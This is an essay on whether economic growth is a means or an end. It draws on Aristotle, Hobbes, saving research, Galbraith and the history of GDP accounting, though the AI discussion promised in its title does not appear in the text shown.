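# Is economic growth a means or an end? What maximising it implies for human values and for AI

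## Means, ends and what economic growth measures

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually report it as the yearly percentage change in real gross domestic product (real GDP), the market value of a country's output adjusted for price changes. The modern world economy normally grows. In *GDP is not enough to tell if people are better off*, UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, counts only two contractions of global activity between 1980 and 2025, one in 2009 during the financial crisis and one in 2020 during the pandemic. People, firms and governments all try to get richer, and philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether wealth is worth having in itself or only for what it makes possible.

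If a policy change raised a country's economic growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, output after 25 years would be about 2.1 times its starting level instead of 1.6 times. One reason to favour the change is that higher incomes would let parents buy better food and medicine for their children, who would then live longer and suffer less. Someone who thinks that longer lives with less suffering are good in themselves may value the extra growth only so far as it leads to them. If the extra output never reached the families, this person would have no reason to want it. Someone else might think a larger economy is good whatever comes of it.

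### Final and instrumental value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) goes through a similar series of questions about helping people in need, and concludes that the answers must end in something whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else. Such a thing has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end, for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because it helps bring about something else. One thing can have both kinds of value. People want health, for example, both for its own sake and because it lets them earn a living.

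Philosophers long contrasted "instrumental" value with "intrinsic" value. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that this contrast confuses two distinctions. The first, between ends and means, concerns how people value things. The second, between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, concerns the source of a thing's value, which may be the thing itself or its relations with other things. A thing can therefore be an end for somebody even though its value depends on circumstances. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not swap it for a plastic parka that keeps the cold out better, so they do not want it merely for warmth, yet nobody would think about coats at all if people did not feel the cold. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, quotes a passage in which Korsgaard allows that people value luxurious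 instruments for their own sakes on condition that the instruments are useful. Fletcher adds that usefulness is only one such condition, and that rarity or historical significance could be others.

Growth might be partly a means and partly an end. Citizens of a country that has rebuilt itself after a war may take pride in its rising output and want the rise to continue for its own sake, but they may still lose all interest in it if the output no longer fed or housed anyone.

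In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Miles Tucker denies that such things have final value. On the first account of final value he examines, a thing has it only if its value does not derive from the value of something else. The coat is good partly because it keeps people warm, and keeping warm is good because it brings comfort and health. This relation is transitive, so the coat's value derives from comfort and health and is not final. One might reply that the coat's value derives only partly from these things. Tucker answers that a knife's value also depends partly on its shape, so this looser test would make almost every tool an end. He prefers to say that the coat has sentimental value.

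According to the encyclopedia, defenders of the mixed view have one remaining argument, that a thing might be good in its own right because it is a means, whatever the worth of what it leads to. This position is coherent but strange when applied to growth, because it implies that an expanding economy would be worth having for its productiveness even if its products were worthless. Tucker's argument is in any case about what has final value, not about what people in fact want, and people can want as an end something that deserves to be only a means.

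The American pragmatist John Dewey objected to fixed lists of ends, arguing that an end in one context is a means in another. Health fits his description, since healthier workers also produce more. This shows that health is a means as well as an end, but it would take a further argument to show that health is only a means.

### Aristotle on wealth and its limit

Aristotle starts from the same regress in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain", so there must be something people want for itself. He thinks wealth is plainly not that thing, because it is "merely useful and for the sake of something else", and he classes it with flutes and other instruments. Honour, pleasure, reason and virtue rank higher because people would choose them even if nothing came of them, but people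 also choose them because they believe these will make them happy. Happiness is the only thing people never choose for the sake of something else. Aristotle uses "happiness" to mean living and acting well over a complete life, not just a pleasant mood.

Even if every chain of reasons must end somewhere, the chains need not all end in the same place, and the regress argument alone does not rule out a person's chain ending in money. Ruling that out requires the further premise that wealth is useful only as a means to something else. Aristotle knew that many people do not live as if they believed this. He remarks that the same man often identifies happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor, and he treats this as confusion about the end. His claim is therefore about what is worth pursuing, and a survey of what people pursue could not refute it.

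In *Politics*, Aristotle distinguishes the art of acquiring what a household or state needs for a good life from the art of making money through exchange. He argues that every art pursues its end without limit, as medicine does health, but limits its means, because the end determines how much of them is useful. A household that treats property as a means can therefore have enough, while someone whose end is wealth can always seek more. Aristotle thinks people slide from the first art into the second because both use the same property, and because many are "intent upon living only, and not upon living well". He recalls Midas, who could starve because everything set before him turned to gold, and complains that some people make even courage and medicine into ways of getting money.

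The limit may still be high. Aristotle himself says that the pursuit of health has no limit, and if people can always live somewhat longer or in somewhat less pain, more laboratories and hospitals may remain useful for a very long time. His argument establishes that a means is worth expanding only while it still serves the end, which is compatible with a great deal of growth. Anyone who calls growth a means also has to say whose lives it is meant to improve, because that affects where the limit falls. In the same book of the *Politics*, Aristotle lists slaves among the household's instruments, so the master's good life determines how much is enough.

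### Wealth, income, consumption and GDP

Aristotle's riches are a stock of useful things. Modern statisticians distinguish several quantities that everyday talk of "getting richer" lumps together. Wealth, or net worth, is the value of what a household or a country owns at a given moment, minus what it owes. Income is what it receives over a period, and consumption is what it spends on goods and services to satisfy present wants. Income minus consumption is saving, which adds to wealth. A family that begins the year with a net worth of 20,000 dollars, receives 40,000 after tax and spends 36,000 on consumption ends the year with 24,000, if its assets keep their prices. Consumption is the closest of these quantities to what Aristotle cared about. Meikle, writing on Aristotle's economics, cites a line of the *Rhetoric* in which wealth consists in using things and not in owning them.

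The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines GDP, in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, as the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. This equals the value of everything its producers make minus the goods and services they use up in production. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 30 dollars, the miller sells the flour to a baker for 50, and the baker sells the bread for 90, GDP rises by 90, not 170, because the price of the bread already includes the wheat and flour. Measured by spending, GDP is the sum of household consumption, private investment, government consumption and investment, and exports minus imports. Because investment counts as well as consumption, a country can raise its GDP for years by building ovens while its households eat no more than before.

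Hulten and Nakamura (2022), in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, describe how buyers' spending becomes revenue for producers, who pay it to workers and owners of capital, who then spend or save it. A country's total output and total income are therefore equal in principle. Comparing years is harder because prices change. Suppose an economy makes only bread: 100 loaves at 2 dollars each in one year, and 103 loaves at 2.10 dollars each in the next. Nominal GDP, which uses each year's own prices, rises from 200 dollars to 216.30, or about 8 percent. Real GDP, which uses the first year's prices for both years, rises from 200 dollars to 206, or 3 percent, the same as the increase in loaves.

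A level is an amount, such as 206 dollars of output in a year, and a growth rate is how fast that amount changes. An economy can permanently raise its level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. The table shows three paths for an economy that starts with an output of 1,000, adjusted for prices.

| Year | 2 percent every year | 3 percent in year 1, then 2 percent | 3 percent every year |
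|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,020 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| 10 | 1,219 | 1,231 | 1,344 |
| 50 | 2,692 | 2,718 | 4,384 |

Raising growth by one percentage point for a single year leaves the economy permanently about 1 percent larger than it would have been, while sustaining that increase for 50 years leaves it 63 percent larger. This is why small differences in growth rates attract so much attention.

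A high growth rate does not by itself mean a high standard of living, or even a larger yearly gain. A country that produces 50,000 dollars per person and grows by 1 percent adds 500 dollars per person in a year, the same as a country that produces 10,000 and grows by 5 percent. If both rates lasted, the poorer country would need about 41 years to catch up. Total output can also grow just because the population does. If both rise by 3 percent, output per person stays the same.

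None of these quantities is welfare, or how well people's lives go. Accounts of a good life differ, over pleasure, the satisfaction of desires or what people are able to do and be, so a claim that growth raises welfare means little until its author says which account they are using. National statisticians have long been careful to distinguish national income from welfare, as was Simon Kuznets, who prepared early estimates of US national income in the 1930s. In his presentation *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability*, Pete Harper (2025), manager of the latest update to the international accounting standard, describes GDP as a summary measure of economic activity and says it does not equal wellbeing. The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter of that standard, directs readers interested in living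 standards to household disposable income, consumption, saving and net worth, and to how these are spread across groups of households.

GDP is related to welfare. Hulten and Nakamura point out that it includes spending on many basic necessities, and they see the open problem as how much wellbeing it leaves out. They would keep GDP as the headline figure for the size of the economy and put measures of wellbeing beside it. An expert group whose secretariat UNCTAD helps to run took a similar position in *Counting what counts*, a May 2026 report to the United Nations that proposes 31 indicators to complement GDP rather than replace it.

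### Three claims that people run together

Much of the argument about growth mixes up a claim about individuals, a claim about societies and a claim about maximising.

The psychological claim that individuals want wealth only as a means is probably too strong, since a single person who wants wealth for its own sake would refute it. A weaker version, that most people want money mostly for what it brings, can be tested against evidence of how they save, spend and work.

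The claim that societies should want growth only as a means is a moral claim, and it does not follow from the psychological one. Every citizen might want income only for comfort while the government wanted a large economy for national greatness, and showing that the government was wrong would take a moral argument. A population of misers would not prove the government right either, because people can want something as an end without it following that public policy should treat it as one. Aristotle held that the good is the same for a person and for a state, though greater and more complete in the state. Someone could reject that political view while agreeing with everything he wrote about money.

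The claim about maximising is that choosing whatever makes output or wealth grow fastest, with no other goal in the balance, harms the ends that growth is supposed to serve. This is a causal claim, and it can be false even if wealth and growth are only means. The country in the earlier example can grow at 2 or 3 percent. If working hours, air quality and the distribution of income would be the same either way, and households would consume more every year on the faster path, then a government that looked only at the growth rate would pick the path that is better for its citizens, even though nobody there valued growth for its own sake. If the faster path instead required everyone to work on Saturdays, and people valued the lost day more than the goods it bought, the same government would pick the worse path. Growth is only a means in both cases, so critics cannot conclude from that alone that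 maximising it is harmful. Nor can defenders conclude that faster growth is always better because growth pays for hospitals. Both groups also need to consider what else the faster path changes and how much people value it.

Maximising growth can do harm even when growth is an end. Someone who values a growing economy, friendship and clean rivers, each for its own sake, can lose a great deal by pursuing growth without regard to the other two. Targeting a number adds another risk, because a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people make it a target (Goodhart's law). How often maximising growth does harm depends on what extra output buys, what people give up to produce it, and who receives it.

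## How wealth gives households security and control

Aristotle thought a household could have enough property, because only so much of it is useful for living well. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a reason why people who want only to live well might never have enough. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, chapter 10 of his *Leviathan* (1651), he defines a person's power as "his present means; to obtain some future apparent good". He counts riches, friends, reputation and good luck as forms of power that people can use to acquire more power.

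In the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that lasts until they die. He explains that even someone content with moderate power might need more, because otherwise they cannot be sure of keeping what they have. Even kings, who have the most power, use laws at home and wars abroad to secure it, he observes.

Suppose a farmer's field is just large enough to feed his family. If his neighbour hires armed men, the farmer needs a bigger harvest to pay for a wall, and the wall makes the neighbour nervous enough to hire more men. Both may want only to eat in peace, but how much each needs depends on what the other has, so neither can settle on a fixed amount. The wall is still only a means, because the farmer would have no reason to build it if a court reliably protected his field. Someone who wanted walls or money for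 their own sake would keep building or saving after the danger had passed.

Hobbes also denies that there is any greatest good of the kind Aristotle described, and thinks happiness consists in moving from one desire to the next. His argument about security does not depend on this, because a person with a single, modest final end would have the same reason to seek more power if rivals threatened that end. He does not think everyone seeks power defensively. He says only that the hope of greater pleasure is "not always" the cause, and that some kings, once secure, go on to seek fame or flattery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a "vain-glorious" minority who enjoy having power over others, and whose presence gives everyone else a reason to strike first. Scholars disagree over whether Hobbes blamed conflict on such passions or on the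 situation rational people face.

More wealth does not always make its owner safer, either. Hobbes remarks that riches without generosity attract envy and no defenders.

### Saving against an uncertain income

A modern household protected by law rarely has to build stronger defences than its neighbours. But it can still lose its income through illness or redundancy, which gives it a similar reason to hold more wealth than it needs today. Economists call it precautionary saving when people save because their future income is uncertain.

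Suppose a household receives 10 this year and will receive either 5 or 15 next year, with equal chances. There are only these two years, savings earn no interest, and the household cares about both years equally. Its utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the household prefers them, is the logarithm of what it consumes each year. An extra unit of consumption is then worth 1 divided by the amount the household already consumes, so a unit matters twice as much when the household consumes 5 as when it consumes 10.

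If the household saves nothing, an extra unit is worth 1/10, or 0.100, this year. Next year it will be worth either 1/5 or 1/15, which averages 0.133. The household therefore gains by moving some consumption to next year, and it should stop when a unit is worth the same in both years. If it saves an amount s, that happens when

1/(10 − s) = ½ × 1/(5 + s) + ½ × 1/(15 + s).

This simplifies to 2s² + 20s − 25 = 0, so s is about 1.12. The household consumes 8.88 this year and either 6.12 or 16.12 next year. If it knew that next year's income would be 10, it would save nothing, because a unit would be worth 0.100 in both years without any saving. Average income is the same in both cases, so the household saves the 1.12 only because of the uncertainty.

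A household that dislikes risk will save as a precaution only if the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster and faster as its consumption falls. That seems plausible for people who might go hungry or lose their home. If an extra unit were instead worth 20 minus the amount consumed, the household would still dislike risk but would have no reason to save. Without saving, an extra unit would be worth 10 this year and an average of 10 next year (15 if income is low and 5 if it is high).

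In this example, saving is purely a means. If an insurer offered to pay the household 5 in a bad year in return for 5 in a good one, the household would accept and stop saving. It would be much better off, because saving 1.12 makes up for only about an eighth of the utility it loses to uncertainty. Wealth is one way to get security, but insurance may be a better one where people can buy it.

Precaution also explains less as households get richer. If the same household starts with another 90 in the bank, uncertainty about next year's income adds only about 0.23 to its saving. Rich people may face larger risks, for instance from a business they own. But if every figure in the original example is ten times larger, the household saves 11.2, the same share of its income as before.

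### Why the rich keep saving

People with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of them. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, the economist Christopher Carroll (2000) looked for the reason in four surveys of US household finances between 1983 and 1995, and in less orthodox evidence such as the remarks of the rich themselves. He began with the life-cycle model, in which people save during their working lives to spend later. An existing version that allowed for uncertain incomes predicted average wealth fairly well. Carroll found that it did so only because it overestimated the typical household's wealth and greatly underestimated that of the richest 1 percent, and these errors cancelled out.

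The model might fit better if it assumed that the rich are more patient. Carroll tested this by lowering the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future wellbeing counts for less, from 3 percent to zero. Predicted wealth rose but remained far below what the richest 1 percent owned. The model also predicts that even patient people will be drawing down their wealth at a substantial rate by about age 80. In the surveys, the wealth of the top 1 percent grew more slowly or stopped growing at around 65, but it did not noticeably fall.

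Retired people who want to spend everything without outliving their money can buy an annuity, which pays an income until death. Carroll calculated that the average household over 65 held about 55 percent of its wealth in annuities, counting home equity, while the richest 1 percent held only 10 percent. He calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, because an annuity does little to cover a sudden, very large medical bill. Social Security, the largest source of annuity income, would also be a small part of a large fortune whatever its owner wanted.

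The rich might instead be saving for their children. In the version of this idea that Carroll examines, parents treat the consumption of later generations much like their own. They should then leave more to their poorer children, and rich people without children should leave nothing. The evidence he collects goes mostly the other way:

- Eight wealthy people discussed their reasons for saving for three hours without once mentioning an inheritance.
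- In the 1992 survey, only 4 percent of the richest 1 percent of households listed an inheritance among their five main reasons to save.
- Among wealthy elderly people with children, 23 percent said they had spent more than their income that year. Essentially none of those without children said so.
- Parents with several children left them roughly equal amounts in about 80 percent of cases.

Some of this evidence is weak. People may not report their motives accurately, and the surveys included too few wealthy, elderly and childless households for Carroll to track how their wealth changed with age. He also cites tax records in which childless people died about as rich as parents did, but these cover only people whose estates paid tax, so they leave out childless people who had spent their fortunes. The evidence gives more support to the claim that children are not the only reason to hold on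 to wealth than to any estimate of how many people save for their children.

Carroll then puts wealth itself into the utility function, so that a person gets utility from both what they consume and what they leave unspent. In his simplest example, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/consumption², and an extra unit of unspent wealth is worth 1/(wealth + 1). The value of an extra unit therefore falls faster for consumption than for wealth as the amounts grow. Someone with lifetime resources of 5 consumes 2 and keeps 3, because an extra unit is then worth 1/4 in either use. The table gives other cases.

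| Lifetime resources | Consumed | Left unspent | Share left unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 percent |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60 percent |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 73 percent |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91 percent |

In Carroll's model, people with resources of 1 or less spend everything, like those in the life-cycle model. Above that level, people save a larger share the richer they are, although everyone has the same preferences. Nobody has to be especially greedy for this to happen, because the model only requires the appeal of extra wealth to fade more slowly than the appeal of extra consumption. Carroll gives the example of Bill Gates, whose fortune press reports then put at 40 billion dollars. If it earned 10 percent a year, Gates would have had to spend over 10 million dollars a day on things that do not last to stop it growing.

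Mordecai Kurz had already explored the idea in work on growth in 1968, and Heng-fu Zou, in *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior*, used it to explain why wealth tends to keep rising with age and why households with and without children save alike. Zou's model contains the life-cycle and bequest models as special cases, so it can always fit the data at least as well as they do, and a good fit is therefore weak evidence for it. Carroll raises a similar worry by quoting the economist Joan Robinson, who complained that utility theory is circular. One can explain any behaviour by assuming that people get utility from it.

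Carroll looks at what rich people and those who observe them have said about their motives. Some describe a love of money, but others describe money as a way of keeping score, or say that they wanted power, standing among their peers or the means to endow a foundation. Carroll argues that these motives differ psychologically but predict practically the same saving. If more wealth always brings more power, a person who wants power will accumulate just as someone who loves wealth would. He has good evidence that the richest households do not save only to pay for later consumption, their own or their heirs', but he does not show that they want wealth as an end. His conclusion explicitly leaves open whether they want it for itself or for what it brings, such as power.

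Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, suggests other reasons people might accumulate wealth. Having it might bring peace of mind, a sense of success, or status and power over others, and some people might continue saving habits they formed while working. In his model, people who get more utility from holding wealth consume less in every period and give less away while they are alive, so they leave more at death. This would help explain why rich people delay gifts to children and charities even when giving earlier would save tax. Utility from holding wealth could either increase or reduce demand for annuities.

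Peace of mind is the security that precautionary saving is meant to provide, so it is odd to list it as a reason for wanting wealth "in itself". Including wealth in the utility function is a convenient way to describe behaviour, but economists can use the same term for a frightened saver and a miser. Kaplow also points out that people who enjoy accumulating wealth will end up with more of it than others. They could be rare and still own much of the population's wealth, so the saving of the very rich is a poor guide to what most people want from money.

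### Income and the sense of control

Psychologists have tried to study motives less indirectly, by measuring what changes in people's lives as their income rises. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth (2021) analysed 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed US adults, whose phones prompted them at random moments to rate how they felt, a measure called experienced wellbeing. He mainly tested whether happiness levels off at high incomes, but he also asked some participants how much they felt in control of their lives. Their answers accounted for 74 percent of the association between income and experienced wellbeing.

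That figure comes from a mediation analysis, a way of estimating how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Killingsworth first found that wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income at a slope of 0.105. He then controlled for the sense of control, in effect comparing people who have different incomes but feel equally in control, and the slope fell by 74 percent, to 0.027. By the same method, trouble paying regular bills accounted for 38 percent of the link. The two figures total more than 100 percent, so they must overlap, presumably because people who cannot pay their bills feel less in control.

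The correlation between log income and experienced wellbeing was only 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how people felt. Control could explain most of this link, and money would still be a minor influence on most people's moods.

A mediation analysis like this one cannot prove that feeling in control improves people's moods. Suppose that higher incomes improve moods only by paying for quieter homes, and that a good mood makes people feel in control. Comparing people who feel equally in control would still shrink the link between income and mood, even though control had no effect on mood, because those people would largely be in similar moods already. Good health or a confident temperament might also raise pay, mood and the sense of control together. Killingsworth did not assign incomes at random, his sample was not representative of the population, and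 he calls his explanation speculative.

For *The Sharp Spikes of Poverty* (2021), Jachimowicz, Frey and colleagues asked 522 Americans about their income, then their sense of control a week later, their distress on 30 evenings, and finally their satisfaction with life. People with lower incomes did not report distress on significantly more days, but their distress was more intense, and a weaker sense of control statistically accounted for part of this difference. In a second study, 376 people explained how they would deal with problems such as poor public transport or a sick relative. Those with higher incomes were more likely to propose paying for a solution, and about as likely as those with lower incomes to turn to family and friends.

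Money might produce control by helping people deal with everyday problems. Jachimowicz and colleagues give the example of a person caught in the rain on the way to the shops, who can take a taxi if they can afford one. The order of the measurements does not show that money produces control, however, because a lasting trait such as optimism could influence everything measured. The correlation between income and perceived control was only 0.14, so people's sense of control must depend mostly on other things. That sense of control does seem to be connected with wellbeing whatever people earn. *Locus of control and subjective well-being* followed Australians over time and adjusted for household income. It found that people who believed more strongly that they controlled their own lives were later somewhat more satisfied and in better mental health.

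Random payments give better evidence because chance decides who gets the money. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment in which 107 people received 1,200 euros a month for three years and 1,580 others formed a control group. All of them were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone on below-average incomes when the experiment began. The payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations and mental health by 0.31 (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). An index combining mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction had kept almost all of its gain 18 months after the payments stopped.

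The recipients also felt more autonomous and financially secure, and they saved about a third of the money. This fits the idea that people use wealth to gain security and control, but there are other possible explanations. People who know that a payment will end after three years should save part of it even if they face no other uncertainty. The experiment randomised only the payments, so it does not establish that feeling more autonomous improved recipients' mood. They also slept longer and spent more time with friends, either of which might have improved it. Bohmann and colleagues describe their analysis of these mechanisms as exploratory.

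A similar US experiment found almost no gain in mental health. Participants received 1,000 dollars a month for three years, and the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.028 standard deviations. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that control explains the difference, because the American payments went to households of three people on average, where each recipient had less say over the money. They note that the Americans were poorer, so the money would normally be expected to help them more. The suggestion is reasonable, but the two countries also differ in health insurance and social benefits, and nobody has yet tested whether the same payment has different effects when recipients have more or less control over it.

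Evidence from poorer countries is more mixed. Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Paying for Happiness*, studied 3,365 very poor households in Malawi, where chance determined which villages received cash first. After a year's worth of payments, caregivers were more satisfied with their lives and more hopeful about the future. Yet when the researchers tested consumption, food security, resilience and hopefulness one at a time, none explained the improvement. A *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income* in low- and middle-income countries found that cash made no significant difference in most of the studies that measured people's belief in their control over events, although one study found a long-term increase. These results count against any general claim that money improves lives mainly by making people feel in control.

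Studies of lottery winners add little evidence on this point. Some of the studies that Bohmann and colleagues summarise found that winning improved mental health, while others found no change or possible harm. Most found some gain in life satisfaction. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020) compared 3,344 Swedish players and found no significant effect of bigger prizes on health or healthy habits 5 to 22 years later. It did not measure whether the winners felt more in control.

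### Status as a rival explanation

People might also want wealth to rank above others. Hobbes connected status with power, writing that "Riches are honourable; for they are power" and that even the desire for great riches is honourable, because it is a sign of the power to obtain them. Carroll cites the economist Robert Frank's argument that people naturally judge themselves by comparison with others. If they compare wealth, the rich have a reason to keep saving long after they can afford anything they might consume.

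Killingsworth asked participants how far they thought money was a sign of success in life. Wellbeing rose more steeply with income among those who thought it was, as one would expect if they enjoyed their position. But they were less happy on average, and they did not appear to be happier than others at any income. People may pursue status even though it does not make them happy, so this finding bears more on whether status is worth wanting than on whether people want it.

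For ordinary households, security and control seem a better explanation than status. Trouble with bills is usually private, and the German recipients put much of their money into savings, which their neighbours could not see. Status is a more plausible explanation for the very rich, whose wealth is hard to explain as precaution, but it is still hard to separate from control. Carroll quotes the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt as saying that anyone who gives away surplus money gives away control, and a rich man's reputation may bring him allies and credit. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would change people's wealth without changing their rank, or keep their wealth secret from everyone they know.

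If economic growth doubled everyone's wealth while prices stayed the same, every household would have a larger reserve against illness or unemployment, but none would move up in the wealth ranking. A farmer and his neighbour would also be no safer from each other, because each could afford twice as many armed men.

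## Why firms and states pursue growth

The managers who decide whether a large company should grow own little of it, so most of the gain from growth goes to other shareholders. The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that managers pursue growth anyway because it protects their own position.

### Why managers want a bigger company

Galbraith thought that power in a large company belongs to its "technostructure", the managers, engineers and other specialists whose combined knowledge it needs to make decisions. Shareholders know too little to overrule them, and have little reason to try while the company pays its usual dividend and finances investment from its own earnings. If earnings fall too low, the company has to raise capital from outsiders, who can ask questions and impose conditions. Managers therefore want a secure minimum of profit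 first, and profit above that minimum adds little to their independence.

Once they have that minimum, Galbraith wrote, managers aim for the fastest possible growth in sales. A growing company creates senior posts, which bring promotion and higher pay. Growth is also the best protection against shrinking. A factory can lay off manual workers and call them back later, but a team of engineers works less well after losing members, and managers who plan cuts may have to dismiss their own colleagues. Companies therefore sometimes accept unprofitable work "to hold the organization together". In this account, growth is a means, and managers with guaranteed posts and salaries would lose most of their reasons to want it.

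An example shows how much freedom a company has when it only needs to earn a minimum profit. It follows the approach of the economist William Baumol, whose work Galbraith cites. A company can sell one unit at 19 dollars, two at 18 dollars each, three at 17 dollars each, and so on. Each unit costs 8 dollars to make.

| Managers' aim | Units sold | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 6 | 14 | 84 | 36 |
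| Highest sales with a profit of at least 32 | 8 | 12 | 96 | 32 |
| Highest sales, whatever the profit | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

If shareholders are content with a profit of 32, managers can sell a third more than the shareholders would choose. Customers also pay less, so managers who want growth may serve them better than managers who want profit, at least where competition is weak. Galbraith's argument applies only to companies that face little competition. *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (Skidelsky, 1996) explains that Galbraith believed a small group of giant corporations dominated economic life.

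### Whether shareholders can stop them

The main reply is that shareholders can replace managers who neglect profit, or sell to a buyer who will replace them. If investors value the company in the example at ten times its profit, it is worth 320 dollars when it earns 32 and 360 when it earns 36. A buyer could pay 330, install new managers, cut output to six units and gain 30. Managers who expect such a bid may choose the higher profit themselves.

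But a takeover costs money. If lawyers, lenders and the premium paid to existing shareholders came to more than 40 dollars, nobody would bid, and the managers could keep selling eight units. They could not safely sell ten, because the company would then be worth only 200 dollars and a buyer could gain far more. The threat of takeover therefore limits how much profit managers can give up for growth, but it need not make them maximise profit.

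Galbraith says that fights for control of large companies occurred almost only where earnings were poor or irregular, which would leave managers of moderately profitable companies fairly safe. He also cites Monsen, Chiu and Cooley's comparison of large companies from 1952 to 1963, in which those controlled by managers earned substantially lower returns on capital than those with a strong owner. This finding counts against the view that shareholders kept all managers in line, but it is weaker evidence that the managers pursued growth, since wasteful or overcautious managers would also have earned less. Owners may also have been more willing to keep control of companies that were doing well.

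The economist Shorey Peterson objected that firms need profits to pay for growth, so pursuing growth leads to much the same behaviour as pursuing profit. Galbraith answered that the prices and costs that maximise growth over any given period differ from those that maximise profit, as in the table. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, most economists accept "pint-sized versions" of his argument. They grant that managers do not always maximise profit, but reject his wider system.

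Investors' power has also changed since Galbraith wrote. As late as 1978, he believed finance was losing control over industry. In a foreword to the 2007 edition, his son James K. Galbraith concedes that the book did not anticipate the early 1980s, when very high interest rates gave lenders far more power over companies. He argues that bankers could wreck a business but did not understand it well enough to run it, and that the pressure led companies to falsify their accounts. He is defending his father's book, but the episode suggests that managers' independence depends on the financial system of the time.

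Giving shareholders more power would not necessarily make companies less interested in growth. A share's price depends on the profits investors expect, so shareholders may demand growth too. They would object only to growth that costs more than it earns.

### Output for the sake of jobs

In his earlier book *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith made a similar argument about whole countries. He thought people in rich countries defend high output more for the jobs and incomes it secures than for the goods. Many of them would hardly miss some of what they buy, such as a new car, but if everyone stopped buying it, the people who make it would lose their wages.

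Galbraith also argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy. Kansas State University's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes his conclusion that "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants". The economist Friedrich Hayek replied that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex, including their love of music and literature, and that learned wants can still be important. Hayek is right that the origin of a want does not determine its worth. But his reply does not affect the argument about jobs, which would apply even if every product were excellent.

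Galbraith thought managers' interest in growth shaped public opinion. Managers like to believe their work serves society, and the public comes to agree with them because it hears every day that higher output is progress. This may help explain why growth is so popular, but governments had their own reasons to measure output and then to pursue its growth.

### From a measure to a target

In 1932 the US Senate ordered the Department of Commerce to estimate national income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) traces the order to Senator Robert La Follette, who wanted more federal spending to end the Depression and needed figures to decide where it should go. A lack of data had already hampered economic planning in the First World War. The department borrowed Simon Kuznets from a private research institute and, according to its report *National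 Income, 1929-32* (1934), put him "in full charge of the work". According to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part 2*, his estimates showed that national income, adjusted for prices, had fallen by 30 percent in three years.

Kuznets warned Congress in his report against reading too much into national income figures. Equitable Growth (2018) quotes his remark, from a section on their uses and abuses, that a nation's welfare "can, therefore, scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* collects other warnings from the report. Kuznets left out unpaid work within families, and he worried that a single exact number would make a complicated economy look simple. He wrote that a 30 percent fall in income did not mean a 30 percent fall in welfare, and that a country with twice another's income could not necessarily carry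 twice the debt.

The figures were still useful for fighting a depression. The British economist John Maynard Keynes used Kuznets's work to estimate that each extra dollar of investment raised US national income by about 2.50 dollars, because the people who received the money spent part of it, and those they paid did the same. At that rate, a government could recover a 100 billion dollar fall in output by spending an extra 40 billion. This gives a government a reason to restore lost output, but not to make output grow forever.

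In the Second World War, governments needed to know how much their economies could produce. Kuznets had wanted a measure closer to welfare, and in 1937 he had proposed subtracting all spending on armaments. If an economy's total output stayed at 100 while its weapons production rose from 10 to 40, his measure would fall from 90 to 60. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle, who says that he was out of tune with his times because welfare was "a peacetime luxury". Kane's *Measures and Motivations* describes the dispute between Kuznets and Milton Gilbert, who prepared the US Commerce Department's first estimates of gross national product (GNP) during the war. GNP is similar to GDP but counts the output of a country's residents, wherever they produce it.

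The department switched to GNP in 1942, when the government urgently needed to know whether the economy could produce enough arms. According to Fogel's *Simon S. Kuznets*, Kuznets then used national accounts to set production targets for military and civilian industries. In *GDP's Wicked Spell* (2015), the historian Dirk Philipsen credits the accounts with helping the Allies outproduce their enemies without crippling their civilian economies.

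Philipsen, a strong critic of growth, says that GDP changed "from measure to goal" soon after the war. Resilience's *Undoing the Ideology of Growth* says economic expansion became a key policy goal in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and links this to the war, the rebuilding of Europe and competition with the Soviet Union. By the early 1960s, governments were paying more attention to how fast output rose than to how large it was. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had called growing production the "battering ram" that would smash capitalism, and the Kennedy administration wanted to answer him. Matthias Schmelzer's *Power, progress, and prosperity* (2016) examines the growth target that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1961.

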